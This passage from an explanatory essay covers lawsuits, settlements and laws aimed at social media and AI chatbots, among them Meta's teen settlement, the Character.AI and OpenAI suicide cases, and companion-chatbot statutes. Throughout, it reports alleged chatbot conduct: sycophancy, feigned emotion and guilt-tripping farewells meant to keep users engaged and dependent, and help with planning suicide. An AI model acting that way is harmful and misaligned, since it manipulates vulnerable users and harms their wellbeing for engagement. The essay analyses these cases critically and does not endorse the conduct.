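The agreement also requires changes to the apps. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these among others for users under 18:

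- a limit of two hours a day, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that Meta's software has not personalised

Meta must also estimate users' ages more accurately and give an independent auditor access to its data and staff. But direct messages are exempt from the time limits, and the agreement leaves the endless feed in place. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), a researcher says the auditor's reports will apparently be confidential, so parents may never see the evidence on whether the changes work.

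### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

A chatbot company cannot so easily deny responsibility for its chatbot's replies, because its own model writes them. But it can argue that the replies are protected speech.

Character.AI tried this defence after Megan Garcia of Florida sued over the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company's chatbots had pushed him towards it. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected the free speech argument "at least for now" (The Star, *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments*, 2025) and let most of the claims proceed.

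Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters express. Her decision was narrower than headlines such as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* suggest. A complaint that Character.AI failed to check users' ages would be about design, but a complaint that a character romanticised death would be harder to classify, because the company chose how to train the model but not the particular sentence. Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle it in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court considered the question.

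The parents of Adam Raine, the Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025, rely on a similar theory in their suit against OpenAI. Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines consider ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In their complaint, they call Adam's death the predictable result of "deliberate design choices", the Daily Journal reports.

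OpenAI replied that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). His history is directly relevant to what caused his death, but the messages directing him to seek help are a weaker defence if, as the family alleges, ChatGPT was also helping him plan his suicide.

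In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let another case proceed, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. He reasoned that related cases in state courts would not settle all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling was procedural and left open whether ChatGPT's output is a product or speech.

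After the families sued, states did too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight October complaints share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they did not come from eight independent investigations.

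In the October suits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They say it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people plan suicide or violence. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Following the attack on Hugging Face, Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

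The states still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that every incident in the complaints may have happened before then. But Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

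The states may avoid much of the dispute about speech by focusing on what OpenAI told the public. A court can decide whether a company misled parents about its safety testing without deciding whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's replies. New Mexico won its verdict against Meta on similar grounds.

### What a price on harm does to competition

Suppose that pleading with users to stay earns a companion app $3 per user each year but causes an average of $10 of harm, most of it to a few people. A company that drops the pleas on its own gives up the $3 while its rivals keep earning it. If courts made every company pay for the harm, each would lose $7 per user by keeping the pleas, and none would have to worry about rivals profiting from them. Winter argued that investors punish managers who incorporate under bad corporate law, and courts can do something similar on behalf of people who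 could not recognise the harm in time.

In practice, few victims sue and fewer win. A harmful feature is profitable if g > q × m × h, where g is what the company earns from the feature, h is the harm it causes, q is the share of that harm for which the company has to pay, and m is the multiple of the harm that courts award. If companies pay for only a fifth of the harm, the expected cost of the pleas falls from $10 to $2, and keeping them is profitable again. If courts doubled every award, as the Los Angeles jury doubled its own with punitive damages, the cost would rise to $4 and the pleas would be unprofitable.

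A company without much money may also ignore the threat of a lawsuit, because it cannot pay more than it has. A large judgment against Character.AI, for example, would have been hard to collect once it was bankrupt. Lawsuits can discourage research too. Meta's internal studies helped Kaley's lawyers, so another company's lawyers might advise it not to study what its chatbot does to lonely people. Meta's settlement partly addresses this by creating an independent foundation that will study teenagers' well-being with data from users who consent.

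The $17 billion does little to change Meta's future incentives, because the guaranteed payments don't depend on how long teenagers spend on Instagram. Under the 1998 tobacco settlement, by contrast, a company pays more when it sells more cigarettes. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) calculates that even the full $17 billion would cost Meta only about ten days' profit a year for ten years, and objects that the company will still earn its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers. The time limits and the threat of further lawsuits probably matter more than the money.

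Time limits put an app at a competitive disadvantage, because teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The agreement addresses this by requiring Meta to pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay the states the same amount, according to Meta (2026). Meta's limit would then fall to one hour per app, and its block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) lists Snap among the companies that would have to join.

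Meta has therefore agreed to pay more and accept stricter rules if its rivals do too. This fits Ichihashi and Kim's finding that rivals can gain from a common limit on addictiveness. Fortune (2026), in the headline of an analysis, instead calls the deal a play to "box in" TikTok and YouTube. Both motives are plausible, but Meta's accounting suggests that it doubts the others will join. It planned to record an expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly today's value of the guaranteed $12.7 billion spread over ten years, at 5% interest, so the expense appears to leave out the conditional payments.

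YouTube and TikTok may still prefer a settlement to a trial. One observer told Scientific American that they have "every incentive to join in". A large enough threat of liability could lead competing companies to adopt a safeguard that none would adopt alone, even if users never asked for it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt, but a law can require every company to change its product beforehand, including those too small or poor to be worth suing. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect in January 2027. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like chatbots in December 2025.

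| Law or draft | Notices and crisis measures | Limits on design for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Say at the start, and every three hours, that the companion is not human; have a procedure for users who mention suicide | None |
| California, SB 243 | Disclose that it is an AI if people could be misled; remind minors every three hours to take a break; have a procedure for suicidal users | None |
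| Washington, HB 2225 | Regular disclosures; a procedure for suicidal users | Bans manipulative techniques aimed at minors, such as feigning loneliness or guilt when they try to leave |
| China, draft | Disclose that it is an AI; suggest a break after two hours of continuous use; have a person take over in a suicide crisis | Bans making dependence a design goal; companions must let users leave easily |

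An early version of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use, but legislators removed that provision. The final law requires notices and also lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them.

Notices alone seem unlikely to reduce dependence. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that advice came from an AI thought less of it but found it just as persuasive. Many Replika users know that their companion is a program and are attached to it anyway. A reminder to take a break could help a user who has lost track of time, but it does not change what the companion says when the user tries to leave.

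Washington's law does apply to an app that tells a departing teenager "I exist solely for you, remember?", and its developer would have trouble defending the line. But the farewell that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment was a hint at "one more thing", which made them curious rather than guilty and is harder to fit into a ban on feigned distress. The Chinese draft would cover this case more simply by requiring a companion service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and it protects adults as well as minors.

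The Chinese approach is more invasive than notices. To detect dependence, a company has to assess its users' emotions and habits, which means monitoring very private conversations. A company could also use this information to keep users talking. A rule against specific tactics requires less surveillance, because an inspector can test an app by pretending to say goodbye, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

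These laws may also miss products that people use mainly for things other than companionship. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs, and that definition may cover ChatGPT. But a definition based on how a company markets its product would leave out many of the people who grew attached to GPT-4o.

### How well the tobacco comparison fits

Lawyers suing a chatbot company need to show only that it designed its product badly or deceived people. The wider claim that chatbots are like cigarettes depends on whether the five features that left smokers unable to punish tobacco companies also apply to chatbots.

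**Addictiveness** fits companion apps better than general assistants, but neither product contains a drug. Nicotine acts directly on the brain, and most regular smokers find it hard to stop. Defenders of chatbots can fairly object that heavy use of a helpful product is not an addiction. However, psychiatrists already recognise one addiction without a drug, gambling disorder, and Kuhl found substantial evidence of addiction in Kaley's case. Most people who gamble never develop the disorder, though, and psychiatrists have no agreed diagnosis of chatbot addiction. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its users showed signs of heightened attachment also looks more like gambling than smoking, with serious trouble for a small share of customers. The share may be larger for companion apps, because they sell attachment and some send pleading messages to users who try to leave.

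Much of the harm to smokers came decades later, but some of the harm alleged in the chatbot cases came much faster. Adam Raine went from using a chatbot for homework to discussing suicidal thoughts with it within seven months. "Delayed harm" therefore describes the worst cases poorly. It better describes the loss of skills among users of general assistants and the slow loss of contact with other people among users of companion apps, both of which may take years to notice.

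Causation is harder to prove for chatbots than it was for cigarettes. Smokers are roughly 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, so about 19 in 20 smokers with the disease would not have got it otherwise. Depression, however, is common among people who have never used a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy chatbot use raised the risk of depression by 20%. The chatbot would then have caused the depression of only one in six depressed heavy users, and no doctor could tell which ones. Even if chatbots harmed thousands of people, it could therefore be hard to prove that they harmed any one of them, unless that person's conversations show how the chatbot contributed. Those conversations are often saved, which gives these plaintiffs a kind of evidence that smokers never had.

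Chatbot companies have a mixed record on **hidden knowledge**. Unlike the tobacco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have published unwelcome findings about their own products. But OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update left out the Slack discussion of sycophancy, and the states allege that the company misled people about its safety testing. Outsiders can test how a companion chatbot handles farewells, but they cannot see retention figures or A/B test results, which would show whether a company knew that a harmful feature was also profitable.

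Makers of companion apps come closer to the tobacco industry than makers of general assistants do in how they recruit young users. Character.AI barred minors from its chatbots only after families had sued. Makers of general assistants have better reasons to serve teenagers, since a good tutor can help them learn, though they may also keep those teenagers as customers when they start work. Cigarette companies, unlike chatbot companies, needed young smokers partly to replace those who died.

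The comparison with tobacco is weakest on whether companies **suppress competition over safety**. AI companies criticise one another in public, as Anthropic did in its Super Bowl adverts, and advertise that their newer models cheat less. No evidence in these cases points to an agreement among AI companies to hide a danger. Companion apps compete on safety less openly, and five of the six that De Freitas and colleagues tested sometimes tried to stop users from leaving.

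The most important difference may be that chatbots do far more good than cigarettes. They help people write software, study physics and, in some trials, feel less lonely for an evening. Cigarette policy aims to have fewer people use the product, so applying it to chatbots would lose much of that benefit. For general assistants, cars are a better comparison, because courts and regulators made them safer without trying to end driving.

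Plaintiffs can reply that they object to particular features. Removing nicotine from a cigarette takes away most of what a smoker pays for, but a companion chatbot can still be good company if it lets users leave without protest. This reply works well for guilt trips, missing age checks and midnight notifications. It works less well for warmth, which comforted some of GPT-4o's users and led others to believe things that were not true. A court that called warmth a defect would be taking away what many of those users valued most.
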